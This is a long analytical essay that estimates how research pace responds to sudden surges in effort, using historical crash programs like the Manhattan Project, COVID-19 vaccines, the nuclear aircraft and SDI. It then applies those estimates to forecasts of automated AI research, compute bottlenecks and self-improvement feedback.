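Vaccines are the pandemic's closest equivalent to a crash program with a single goal. The fastest vaccine development before 2020, for mumps, took four years in the 1960s, and predictions of a COVID-19 vaccine by the summer of 2021 seemed highly optimistic. American regulators authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11, 2020, eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, and Moderna's a week later.

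Both companies used messenger RNA, which carries instructions for the body's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus. Scientists had worked on the method for decades. Others, studying MERS, had learned how to hold the coronavirus's spike protein in the shape that best trains the immune system, and Agarwal and Gaule cite evidence that the long, unsuccessful search for an HIV vaccine also contributed. This earlier work allowed Moderna to give its first volunteer a dose nine weeks after seeing the virus's genetic sequence.

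The companies then overlapped steps that usually follow one another. They planned large trials while small ones were still running, and regulators reviewed results as they arrived. Under Operation Warp Speed, which began with a budget of about $10 billion, the American government paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Early manufacturing did not speed up authorization, but it meant that millions of doses were ready soon afterward.

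Extra effort shortened some steps much more than others. A large trial has to wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease, and Pfizer's final analysis used 170 cases among about 43,000 people. With a tenth of the volunteers, the same number of cases would have taken about ten times as long, so λ for this step was close to 1. Cases also came quickly because the epidemic happened to be severe. But volunteers had to wait three weeks between doses, and regulators wanted two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of them. Those two waits took up nearly three of the four and a half months between the start of the large trial and the authorization. More money could not have shortened them, so they limited how much extra effort could help, as the wait for Hanford's plutonium did in 1945.

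| Time without the surge | k = 10 | k = 100 | k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| 4 years | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 10 years | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

*Implied λ, calculated with 11 months from sequence to authorization.*

The surge factor is as uncertain as the time saved. Few groups worked on coronavirus vaccines before 2020. If their combined spending was $10 million to $100 million a year, which is a guess, a $10 billion program was 100 to 1,000 times as large. Most of the $10 billion paid for manufacturing and purchases, so counting only research would give a smaller factor, perhaps close to 10. If a vaccine would have taken ten years without the surge, a factor of 10 gives a λ just above 1. But that row of the table ignores the earlier work on messenger RNA, which would have made even a poorly funded vaccine quicker to develop than older ones. The table also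 counts regulators' willingness to overlap steps as an effect of effort, which makes λ too high, while the waits make it too low.

By mid-December 2020 the World Health Organization's list had 222 COVID-19 vaccine candidates, and about a quarter had reached tests in people. As with the two routes to the bomb, working on several candidates in parallel saved little time in hindsight, since the first authorization would have come at most a week later if either of the first two vaccines had failed. But the other vaccines that worked added to the supply, which was short for most of 2021.

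Comparing vaccine candidates avoids guessing how long a vaccine would have taken without the surge. Agarwal and Gaule found that American and Chinese candidates moved about two months faster on average than those from other countries, after allowing for the type of vaccine. Every developer could sell to the same world market, so they attribute the difference to early support, such as Operation Warp Speed. This is plausible, but countries with more early money also had more experienced companies. Agarwal and Gaule also lack spending figures for each candidate, so the cost of the two-month gain is unknown.

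## Are the famous successes a fair sample of crash programs?

People still cite the atomic bomb, the Moon landing and the COVID-19 vaccines in large part because they all succeeded. Estimating λ from these cases assumes that they resemble crash programs in general. They may not, because governments tend to start such programs when success already looks near, the programs take researchers from other fields, and people forget the ones that fail.

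### Goals that were already close

Governments rarely multiply a field's budget a hundredfold until a discovery has put the goal within reach, as fission did for the bomb and messenger RNA research did for the COVID-19 vaccines. Crediting the surge with that earlier progress makes λ look higher than it is.

Suppose a field's earlier record suggests that a goal is 30 years away, and a hundredfold surge in research effort achieves it in five. The implied λ is 0.39. But if a recent discovery had already cut the remaining time to 15 years, λ is only 0.24.

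Officials can also be wrong about how near a goal is. In 1952 the US Air Force expected a nuclear-powered aircraft to fly by 1957, and none ever has. Famous programs are mostly the ones whose sponsors were right, so their goals were probably closer than those of crash programs in general.

### Researchers taken from other fields

Most people in a crash program were already researchers, so these programs can take effort away from other work. By late 1941 the wartime research agency's projects involved most of the top physicists in the United States, and COVID-19 trials displaced some trials for other diseases. According to the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited federal programs for Congress, people had the idea of a nuclear-powered aircraft during World War II but did not pursue it at the time because the atomic bomb was more urgent.

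Such a shift can speed up one field while slowing research as a whole. Suppose a country has 100 equal fields of 10 researchers each, and λ is 0.4. If the government moves half the researchers in every other field into one favored field, that field grows from 10 people to 505 and progresses 4.8 times as fast. Each year, it gains an extra 3.8 years of ordinary progress, while the other 99 fields each slow down by 24 percent and together lose 24 years of ordinary progress. The move is worthwhile only if progress in the favored field is at least 6.3 times as valuable as progress elsewhere. That may well be true in a war or a pandemic, but the favored field's 4.8-fold speedup still overstates the country's gain. Even if λ were 1, the country would only break even if progress in every field were equally valuable.

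Diversion can also make the implied λ too low if a program takes over existing projects that the baseline leaves out. The baseline for Apollo, for example, may leave out earlier military work on missiles.

### Failures that nobody counts

Leaving out failures makes λ look higher than it is. Suppose three programs each increase research effort a hundredfold. Everyone believes their goals are 30 years away at the normal pace, but they are really 15, 30 and 60 years away. If λ is 0.4, the programs need 2.4, 4.8 and 9.5 years. Sponsors cancel any program that hasn't succeeded after five years, so only the first two finish. A historian who studies those two and assumes each goal was 30 years away would estimate λ as 0.55 and 0.40, an average of 0.48. The cancelled program would have given 0.25 if it had finished, and including it brings the average back to 0.40.

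An error of 0.08 is small compared with the uncertainty about how long any of these goals would have taken without a surge. But the error would be twice as large for tenfold surges, and it grows with the share of failures.

### The nuclear-powered aircraft

In May 1946 the US Army's air force hired the Fairchild Engine and Airplane Corporation to study whether a reactor could power a military aircraft, which could then fly much farther and longer than one that burned ordinary fuel. A review led by MIT concluded in 1948 that nuclear flight was very likely possible, given enough money and skilled people. According to the chronology *Giving Wings To The Atom*, the review forecast that it would take 15 to 20 years and cost $2 billion. The chronology lists 444 people on the project that December, 164 of them technical staff.

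Full development began in 1951. When the program ended ten years later, it had cost $1.04 billion and employed more than 7,000 contractor staff, 16 times as many as in 1948. Average spending rose about 24-fold, from $4 million a year during Fairchild's study to about $100 million a year afterwards.

The government paid for two rival engines. General Electric's, which cost about $563 million, heated air by passing it directly through the reactor. Pratt & Whitney's, which cost $280 million, used liquid metal to carry heat from the reactor to the engine.

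No aircraft ever flew on nuclear power, and nobody built a prototype, but engineers made progress on the ground. In 1954 Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran a reactor at the temperatures a jet engine needs, for about $4 million. Idaho National Laboratory describes a later series of tests that began with a reactor producing 20 megawatts of heat and ended with one running two jet engines at once. By January 1961 General Electric could start the engines on nuclear heat alone.

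The program's managers kept changing its purpose. GAO's history divides the nine years from April 1952 into eight periods with different objectives, including a test aircraft, a supersonic bomber and reactor research with no plan to fly. After a budget cut in 1953, General Electric dropped a reactor for which it had already made most of the major parts. The Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the reactors, asked the Defense Department in December 1948 how much the military wanted the aircraft, and waited more than two years for an answer. GAO concluded that such a complex program could not reach its goal efficiently without more stable objectives. But GAO could measure only $20 million of waste, about 2 percent of the total, with $17 million spent on facilities that engineers hardly used and $3 million on unused designs.

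President Kennedy ended the nuclear-powered aircraft program in March 1961. He told Congress that a militarily useful aircraft was still very remote and that a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. According to *The US Air Force's Bid to Develop Nuclear-Powered Aircraft*, accurate missiles and the growing interest in space had also made the aircraft less attractive.

The program was four years late by the Air Force's 1952 schedule but roughly on time by the 1948 forecast. Its last plan was for a flight by mid-1965, about 17 years after the forecast, though that date might have slipped again, as earlier ones had. Based on Kennedy's figure, the total cost would have been $2 billion or more.

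### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced a program to make nuclear missiles obsolete by finding ways to shoot them down. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993) puts the cost of this program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), at $30.4 billion through fiscal 1993. In July 1962 an American interceptor had already passed close enough to a test warhead to destroy it, but stopping thousands of warheads hidden among decoys was harder. SDI's planners hoped that lasers and particle beams could help.

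Managers of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) planned as if only technical progress would limit their speed, but Congress gave them an average of 29 percent less than they requested. The program also took over existing projects from other parts of the Defense Department. GAO warns against directly comparing funding before and after SDI began, so there is no reliable estimate of how many times larger funding became.

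The Strategic Defense Initiative's work on lasers and particle beams is a useful case because its managers wrote down their objectives in 1984. They planned to spend $5.7 billion over six years and spent about $4.9 billion over nine.

| Weapon | Objectives met by 1993 | Spending compared with the 1984 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical laser in space | 3 of 4 | 78% |
| Ground-based laser | 1 of 5 | 72% |
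| Neutral particle beam | 4 of 8 | 106% |

*Figures from Spencer, Walter and Baird (1993), in *Ballistic Missile Defense*, a separate GAO report. The program's own managers judged which objectives they had met.*

The particle beam received more than its planned budget and still met only half its objectives, so a shortage of money can't explain all the delays. The ground-based laser did worst partly because managers decided in 1990 to redesign it for use in space.

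The Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and President George H. W. Bush redirected SDI that year toward defending against small attacks. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative* (1992) found that repeated design changes and unsolved technical problems put the promised protection at risk. In May 1993 the Secretary of Defense declared the end of the "Star Wars" era, using the program's popular nickname. Work on smaller defenses continued under a new name, with $3.8 billion requested for the next year.

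### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry ran the Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1992. It aimed to build computers that used many processors at once to reason by rules of logic. The project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa (1993), *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*. It is unclear how much Japan spent on such research before 1982, so the project's surge factor is unknown too.

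*R&D History of the FGCS Project* describes how the project's managers planned it in three stages and tied the budget to results. The managers also claimed to have built the fastest machine for processing symbols. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, praised the large gains from using many processors. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, wrote that most foreign researchers admired the project's vision but saw its lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure. Ordinary microprocessors were getting faster every year, which left little room for specialized machines. Tick thought the project's less visible success was training a generation of computer scientists, though he may have been generous because he had worked at its institute.

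When the ten years were up, the government offered the software free to anyone. According to a New York Times report reproduced by San José State University, the project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted.

### Why they fell short

| Cause | Nuclear aircraft | SDI | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing science or technology | reactors light and hot enough for flight | beam power, long-range tracking, software | reasoning machines that could compete with ordinary computers |
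| Physical limit | none that a 1960 expert panel could see | none established by 1993 | none reported |
| Goal that lost its value | missiles could reach the same targets | the Soviet Union broke up | ordinary microprocessors improved |
| Poor organization | eight objectives in nine years | plans that assumed money Congress didn't provide | little sign |

All three programs lost much of their purpose while they were running. That loss isn't independent of λ, because a slow program gives rivals and political events more time to overtake it. A nuclear aircraft that flew in 1957 would have faced less competition from missiles than one planned for 1965. But the breakup of the Soviet Union didn't depend on the pace of laser research.

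### What a missed goal can reveal

A program can greatly speed up research and still fail because its goal was too far away. Of the three programs, only the nuclear aircraft has a usable surge factor, so it can be roughly compared with the successes.

| Time to a first flight without the surge, from 1951 | Implied λ if an aircraft had flown in mid-1965 | Highest λ consistent with no flight by March 1961 |
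|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 30 years | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| 50 years | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| 100 years | 0.61 | 0.72 |

*Calculated with a surge factor of 24.*

The last column shows how to include a cancelled program in an estimate. The program hadn't succeeded after ten years, so its λ must be below the value that success in exactly ten years would imply. These upper bounds cover about the same range as the figures for the bomb and the Moon landing. A well-known failure is therefore not by itself evidence of a lower λ, though how long the work would have taken without the surge is again a guess.

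The success rate of crash programs depends as much on how well sponsors chose their goals as on how well research responded to effort, so it can't be used on its own to estimate λ. Suppose λ is 0.4 and a hundredfold surge lasts five years, completing about 32 years of ordinary progress. A sponsor who picks goals 20 years away always succeeds, while one who picks goals 40 years away always fails. In fields where λ is only 0.2, the same surge completes about 13 years of progress, but a sponsor who picks goals ten years away still succeeds every time. A government can use a success rate to judge how likely its next program is to reach its goal, but estimating λ requires a continuous measure of output, such as a reactor's power for its weight.

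SDI's list of objectives comes closer to such a measure, but progress on it has to be compared with something. The three weapons together met 8 of 17 objectives in nine years, 31 percent of the planned pace, on 54 percent of the planned yearly spending. If the plan was accurate, these figures imply a λ of 1.9, so halving the effort would cut the pace by almost three quarters. A far more likely explanation is that the planners were too optimistic. The pace of laser improvement before 1984 would be a better comparison, though the objectives would also have to be equally difficult.

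### How to choose a fair sample

The three failures aren't a fair sample either, because they were chosen for being failures. A fair one would include every program whose effort rose by more than a stated factor, and researchers would have to fix the rules before looking at the results:

- Include every program whose yearly spending or research staff, after inflation for spending, rose at least tenfold within five years. Set a minimum size, since a very small budget can grow tenfold without anyone attempting much.
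- Find the programs in budget records, not in histories of technology, whose authors have already chosen what was worth remembering.
- Count related work elsewhere in the baseline, so that moving old projects under a new name doesn't look like a surge.
- Record the goal, the deadline and the forecasts that people made at the start.
- Choose a yearly measure of output in advance, and keep cancelled programs in the sample as upper limits on λ.

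The Manhattan Project easily passes the tenfold test. Apollo passes only narrowly if the count starts in 1961, and fails if earlier missile research belongs in the baseline. The increases for cancer, energy and health research were too small. The nuclear aircraft program passes if judged by its average spending over the decade, but its budget was cut in 1953 and may not have risen tenfold within five years. Classifying SDI and the Fifth Generation project would require better baselines.

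Even these rules would favor governments that publish their budgets. Soviet officials kept the accounts of their failed Moon program secret, and other countries probably have failed crash programs that outsiders have never heard of.

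## How far does a crash program resemble automated AI research?

If a surge of AI researchers worked very differently from a surge of people, even an unbiased sample of crash programs would be little help in forecasting AI progress. The scenario that Davidson and Houlden simulate is the best one for the comparison because they define the surge precisely.

### A jump of 900 times

In one scenario, 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher, so a company with 1,000 researchers would have 30,000 AI researchers doing as much thinking as 900,000 people. This increase is based on a rough estimate of computing power. If AI needs as much computation as a human brain, estimated at 10^15 operations a second, a company that can run 10^21 operations a second has the equivalent of a million people.

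Nobody pauses the work to understand new systems or check that they are safe and legal, and the compute available for research stays constant.

The first effect on the pace of software progress is

speed-up = (copies^λ × speed)^α

where α is the share of progress that comes from thinking instead of from experiments. Davidson and Houlden set α at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, which gives their speed-up of about 15 times. The extra copies contribute a factor of 2.8 (30^0.3) and the extra speed a factor of 5.5 (30^0.5).

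This result depends on treating thinking speed separately from the number of researchers. If thinking 30 times as fast brought the same losses as hiring 30 times as many people, the pace would rise by a factor of 900^0.3, or only about 7.7. That is close to the median of 8 that Davidson and Houlden use in their simulation.

The result depends even more on α. The researchers surveyed for AI 2027 expected to work 40 percent slower with a tenth of their compute. If that pattern held for any change in compute, α would be 0.78 and the speed-up would be 70-fold. If compute instead makes up two thirds of research input, as in Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI, α is a third and the speed-up is sixfold.

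The surge factors for the Manhattan Project and Apollo counted everything the money bought, including equipment, so the scenario has to be measured the same way to compare them. On that basis, 900 times the thinking with the same compute is a 30-fold surge if α is 0.5, and about a tenfold one if α is a third. In total effort, then, the scenario is closer to Apollo than to the Manhattan Project.

### How each difference affects the forecast

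| Feature | Crash programs | Automated AI research | Effect on AI progress, compared with a crash program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the jump | about 10 to several thousand times | 900 times the labor, about 10 to 30 times all inputs | slower if extra effort stops helping |
| Equipment | grew along with staff | fixed | slower |
| Speed of thought | unchanged | 30 times as fast | faster |
| Recruitment and training | took months or years | copies start fully trained | faster |
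| Coordination | meetings, reports and managers | shared records, perhaps shared internal states | probably faster |
| Errors | people with different training | copies with the same training | slower |
| Goal | one fixed result | improvement without an end point | slower later on |
| Feedback | weak | better AI adds more research labor | faster after the first jump |

The size of the jump matters most if there is a ceiling on useful parallel effort, as Trammell proposes. Davidson and Houlden also ran a version of their simulation that allows for the easy improvements weaker AI systems would already have made. In this version, the speed-up from AI builds gradually over five years while compute grows about 4,000-fold. The chance of fitting ten years of progress into one year is 32 percent, compared with 17 percent without the gradual build-up. They think this is probably because this version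 assumes a higher r and more room for software to improve.

The biggest difference that favors crash programs is that they could expand their equipment along with their staff. NASA built launch pads and test stands before it needed them, and MIT's radar laboratory could buy parts for 4,000 people. In the AI scenario, 30 AI systems with three chips each replace a researcher who had 90 chips for experiments. Because the systems also think 30 times as fast, each has 1/900 as much computing per hour of thought as the researcher did. Los Alamos faced a similar constraint while it waited for plutonium, since hiring more physicists would not have made Hanford's reactors produce it faster.

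No past surge made researchers think faster. Wartime scientists could work longer hours, but going from 40 to 60 hours a week increases working time by only half. An AI researcher running at 30 times human speed would do a year's thinking in about 12 days. Extra people can't speed up work in which each idea depends on the one before, so this is where faster thinking helps most. But it doesn't shorten an experiment that needs a week of computing, and while waiting for the result the researcher could have done 30 weeks of human thinking.

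AI copies also avoid most of the problems of recruiting people. The Manhattan Project lost about one worker in six every month, and scientists who move to a new field do less influential work there. Suppose a crash program expanded its staff a hundredfold and its implied λ was 0.4, but its newcomers achieved only 30 percent as much as specialists. Its effective staff then grew only 31-fold, and λ would have been about 0.54 if the newcomers had been as productive as specialists. In this respect, a λ taken from a crash program is probably too low for AI copies, and it also includes the effect of the higher wages that a surge in hiring causes.

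Coordination is harder to judge. A team of 30,000 has about 450 million pairs of members who might need to talk. AI copies could share records instantly, and Davidson and Houlden suggest that they might also share their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words. They guess that better coordination could make learning three to ten times as efficient, but they include that gain in their estimate of how far software can eventually improve, not in the first jump.

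Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging the judgments of 30 copies about which experiment to run is only as accurate as averaging those of about 8 independent experts. Adding more copies never makes the average more accurate than that of 10 independent experts. Training several different models would make their errors more independent, but would use up scarce compute. Scherer saw a similar problem in human teams that follow the same leading scientists.

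A fixed goal can make a crash program's research look more productive than it was. NASA saved time by finding an easier way to land on the Moon, and a sponsor can accept a crude design that meets the goal. AI progress has no fixed endpoint, and each improvement makes the next one harder to find. The formula for implied λ omits this growing difficulty, but a forecast of several years of AI progress has to include it.

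### The dispute over compute

Davidson, in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), counts limited compute among the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion. Researchers need to test their ideas, and a company with a fixed number of chips might soon have far more ideas than it can test. The disagreement is about how well extra thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. A standard formula for total research input is

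input = (s × C^θ + (1 − s) × L^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

C and L are compute and labor relative to their levels before the surge, and s is compute's share of research input then. When σ is 0, research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions, so extra labor alone achieves nothing. When σ is above 1, labor can largely replace compute.

| σ | Total research input with 900 times the labor | Pace of progress if λ is 0.6 |
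|---|---|---|
| 0 | no change | no change |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 30 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 240 times | 27 times |

*Calculated from the formula with s at one half and compute fixed. Faster thinking counts here as more labor.*

Davidson and Houlden's calculation sets σ at 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Whitfill and Wu, gives two estimates. The one that assumes experiments need not grow with the largest models falls near the bottom of the table, and the one that assumes they must is in the top row. Whitfill and Wu warn that they had limited data on research compute and wages.

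The economist Benjamin Jones argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) that bottlenecks are common in research. He divides research into tasks that machines or people perform and combines them with a formula like the one above. He cites estimates of θ for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. All were below zero, and the median was about −1, which corresponds to a σ of 0.5. The estimates relied on differences among the people in research teams, so they are only indirect evidence about computers.

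Equipment and other non-labor costs account for about a third of research spending. In Jones's model, making machines infinitely good at the tasks they already do would make progress only 2.25 times as fast, because people would still do everything else at the old speed. If AI could take over only half of those machine tasks, progress would be 1.44 times as fast.

Automating human tasks matters much more. With infinitely capable AI, automating 25 percent of the tasks people now do would make progress at most 4 times as fast, and automating 90 percent at most 225 times as fast. These limits assume a laboratory can move money from fast tasks to slow ones. A company with fixed compute can't buy more experiments, so its limits would be lower.

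Jones supports his view with examples of tools that were far better than people at one task. A computer can do in a minute a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't sped up nearly as much. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, won its developers a Nobel Prize but has not by itself made drug development much faster. In these examples one task sped up while the others didn't, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's scenario every thinking task speeds up at once, leaving experiments as the main constraint.

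How much that constraint matters depends on what kind of field AI research is. Jones names software design as a field that a superintelligent AI could speed up enormously, because nearly all the work is thinking. He expects much smaller gains in fields such as particle physics, where experiments are a large part of the work. AI research is software design, but it also uses a lot of equipment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10 percent. Skipping final training runs would therefore free little compute for experiments.

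Extra researchers could also get around the shortage of compute. AI 2027's forecast suggests they could do this by running smaller experiments, choosing experiments better and wasting less computing. It estimates a fivefold speed-up from AI that matches the best human programmers and a 417-fold speed-up from AI that is better than the best human researchers. Davidson and Houlden argue that companies' growing compute hasn't let them run more experiments at the scale of their largest models, because those models have grown too. They also think that improvements made after the main training run depend much less on large experiments.

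One way to judge the effect of more labor is to imagine a company with the same compute but 30 times fewer researchers, each thinking 30 times more slowly. Davidson and Houlden suggest that anyone who expects this company to progress much more slowly should take seriously the possibility that AI researchers would speed progress up a lot. But the two effects need not be the same size. With σ at 0.5 and λ at 0.6, the slow company would progress about 39 times more slowly than a normal one, while 900 times the normal labor would make progress only 1.5 times as fast.

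The same example shows a weakness in the formula. If the slow company's managers assumed that thinking and compute contributed equally there, they would conclude that restoring normal staffing could at most double its research input. The limit therefore depends on whether AI companies are now short of researchers or of compute. That balance still seems to be changing, as the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading companies about two- to threefold, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

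### More researchers or better ones

Crash programs mostly add people, and as they grow they run out of the best ones, as the wartime research agency did with physicists. Automated AI research could produce better researchers as well as more of them, and it is hard to say how many average researchers a better one is worth.

Tadepalli objects that the economist Charles Jones's equation measures all research labor on a single scale. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, which Tadepalli considers implausible. His own model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from its efficiency at those tasks.

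Neither greater efficiency nor a wider range of tasks is enough alone. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If it only learns new tasks, the same compute is spread over more of them, so the total amount of AI labor doesn't grow. He estimates that each doubling in the length of the tasks AI can do automates about 60 percent of the remaining human work. In 80 percent of his simulations, efficiency improves more slowly than the range of tasks AI can do.

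Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling training efficiency is equivalent to doubling the number of AI copies twice, because a better model is more useful as well as cheaper. Small AI experiments suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5.

Converting researchers' ability into an equivalent number of researchers looks less strange when done in small steps. Suppose a slightly better researcher is worth three average ones, and tripling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Six such steps would make progress about 11 times as fast, even if no number of average researchers could match that. But this assumes that every step is worth as much as the last, including steps beyond the best human researchers, where there are no data.

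This objection hardly affects the first jump, because Davidson and Houlden define the AI systems as equal in ability to the people they replace. It becomes serious once those systems start building better ones.

### When the output does the research

The products of crash programs sometimes helped the next stage of the same work, as when early reactor plutonium showed Los Alamos that the gun design would fail, but they didn't increase the number of people doing it. With automated AI research, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so research effort keeps growing without new hiring. Chan and colleagues note that other technologies have had feedback loops, such as better computer chips that run better chip-design tools. Estimates of r for chips already include the effect of that loop.

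Cunningham and colleagues try to measure how strong this loop is now. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' results on many tests into one score. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating on its own if each one-point gain raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. From reports of how much faster engineers work, they roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since AI coding agents arrived. At that rate, progress would not keep accelerating without more people or compute. But they think the figure has been rising, and they stress that both their data and their model are very uncertain.

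They also warn that a loop might improve only part of what AI can do. AI could become better at tasks that computers can easily check, such as making programs run faster, without improving as much at work that matters to the wider economy. Even in AI research, progress could surge and then be limited by the parts that AI can't help with.

Long development cycles can also slow the self-improvement loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* compares the strength of feedback with how fast further progress gets harder. The effects of an improvement shrink from one generation of systems to the next if feedback is weaker, and grow if it is stronger, but the time needed to develop each new system limits how quickly they can build up. Companies that share their advances could start such a loop together even if none could do so alone.

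Davidson and Houlden tested one such delay in a version of their simulation where the company has to use some of its software gains to shorten training runs as progress speeds up. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one year barely changed, at 57 percent with the delay and 56 percent without it.

Their median values can be used to separate the effect of the initial jump in labor from the effect of feedback. They assume that software has recently been doubling every three months, where a doubling is any gain worth as much as having twice as many AI researchers. If labor jumped and stayed at its new level, as in a crash program, progress would slow as improvements got harder to find. With feedback, labor keeps growing as the software improves.

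| First jump in the pace of progress | Software doublings in the first year, without feedback | Software doublings in the first year, with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 5 | 9 |
| 8 times | 11 | 26 |
| 32 times | 17 | 34 |

*Calculated from Davidson and Houlden's equations, with r starting at 1.2, an exponent on labor of 0.3, and 44 doublings left before software reaches its limit. Software now doubles four times a year.*

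Crash programs can help with the first column because they are evidence of how fast a field speeds up when effort suddenly multiplies, but they cover only part of the AI jump. In the calculation that gives a factor of 15, extra copies contribute 2.8, and estimates of λ from past surges can test that figure. The factor of 5.5 from faster thinking has no historical counterpart, and estimating the effect of fixed compute requires evidence from AI companies.

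The gap between the last two columns depends on r, and the crash programs provide almost no evidence about r. Most of them have no yearly record of progress that could be used to estimate how quickly the work got harder, and none had a research workforce that grew because the technology improved.

Davidson and Houlden reached their r of 1.2 largely by judgment. They started with 1.4 for computer vision, then raised it to about 4 and lowered it to 3 through adjustments like those Eth and Davidson had made. They lowered it again to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger hardware to find new methods for, and to 1.2 because returns would probably worsen before full automation. None of these adjustments can be checked against the Manhattan Project or Apollo.

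The size of the first jump still affects how much feedback adds in the first year: only about 4 doublings after a twofold jump, but 15 after an eightfold one. Davidson and colleagues simulate a slower path, in which AI does all software research and 5 percent of research in other fields, and find that explosive growth arrives within six years. Over several years, the strength of feedback and the growth of compute matter more than the first jump, so evidence from crash programs is most useful for the first year.

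## What have sudden increases in AI-produced research work shown so far?

A small version of the AI surge has already begun. Since early 2025, AI systems have taken over most of the programming and some of the experimental work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, although people still choose the problems. Researchers can study this surge like the earlier ones, by comparing the rise in research input with the change in the pace of progress. They can also experiment on it more easily, by giving the same problem to one AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to work through a task by itself) and then to a hundred.

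### How much research input has grown

Most of the figures come from AI companies themselves. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote over 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer there added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

Claude also led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, compared with less than 1 percent in February, as Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. About 30,000 agents were running at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic based the 26 percent on Slack messages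 and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

None of these numbers is a surge factor. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In its March 2026 poll of 130 of its research staff, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of technical workers outside Anthropic that found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a study of experienced programmers in early 2025 that found AI made them less productive.

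They also quote OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute used for its own AI coding grew 100-fold in the first half of 2026. A share can't exceed 100 percent, so this one must have started at 1 percent or less, and its growth is a poor measure of the growth in total research input.

If AI has made researchers two to four times as productive and labor makes up half of research input, total input is 1.4 to 2 times what it would have been without AI. If labor makes up only a third, it is 1.3 to 1.6 times. The surge so far is therefore about as large as the doubling of the NIH budget, and surges of that size are the least useful for estimating λ.

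### Has progress sped up?

Anthropic notes that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete reliably has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier, which is 1.75 times as fast. If the rise in AI labor caused all of that change and at most doubled the input, λ would be at least 0.81, and it would be above 1 if input rose less than 1.75 times. Most of the change more likely had another cause, such as the growth of compute.

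According to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Epoch AI thinks its index of test results has followed a faster trend since early 2024. That was a year before Claude wrote much of Anthropic's code, so AI-written code probably didn't start the faster trend. Todd thinks AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

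One reply is that the effects take time to appear. An improvement that researchers find today affects test scores only after a company has trained a model with it, so the research organization METR (2026) calls test scores a lagging measure.

The amount of code produced may also be a poor measure of research. Anthropic's staff use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as repairs engineers had put off for years. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such fixes are valuable but contribute little to discovering better AI methods. Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a bottleneck as people and agents produce more code.

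### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues' threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, a 15 percent rise in research productivity for each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, comes from a condition on three numbers:

r × e × 6.5 > 1

They set r, the returns to research, at 1 because they estimate that training efficiency and research input have each been tripling every year. In their model, e is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the index, and 6.5 is the number of points a model gains when its training compute rises 2.7 times (one unit on a natural log scale). With r at 1, e must exceed 0.15.

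Their estimate of 9 percent per point spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported across the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. It assumes that AI was not yet helping when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out. A twofold gain would give 4 percent, and even the eightfold rise in code would give only 13 percent.

The threshold is less certain than this comparison suggests, because estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ widely.

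| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | r | Threshold for e |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | initial training of small models | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | initial training of the largest models | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | initial training | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | all stages of development | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10 times | all stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

*Calculated from the yearly gains that Cunningham and colleagues collect, with research input tripling each year.*

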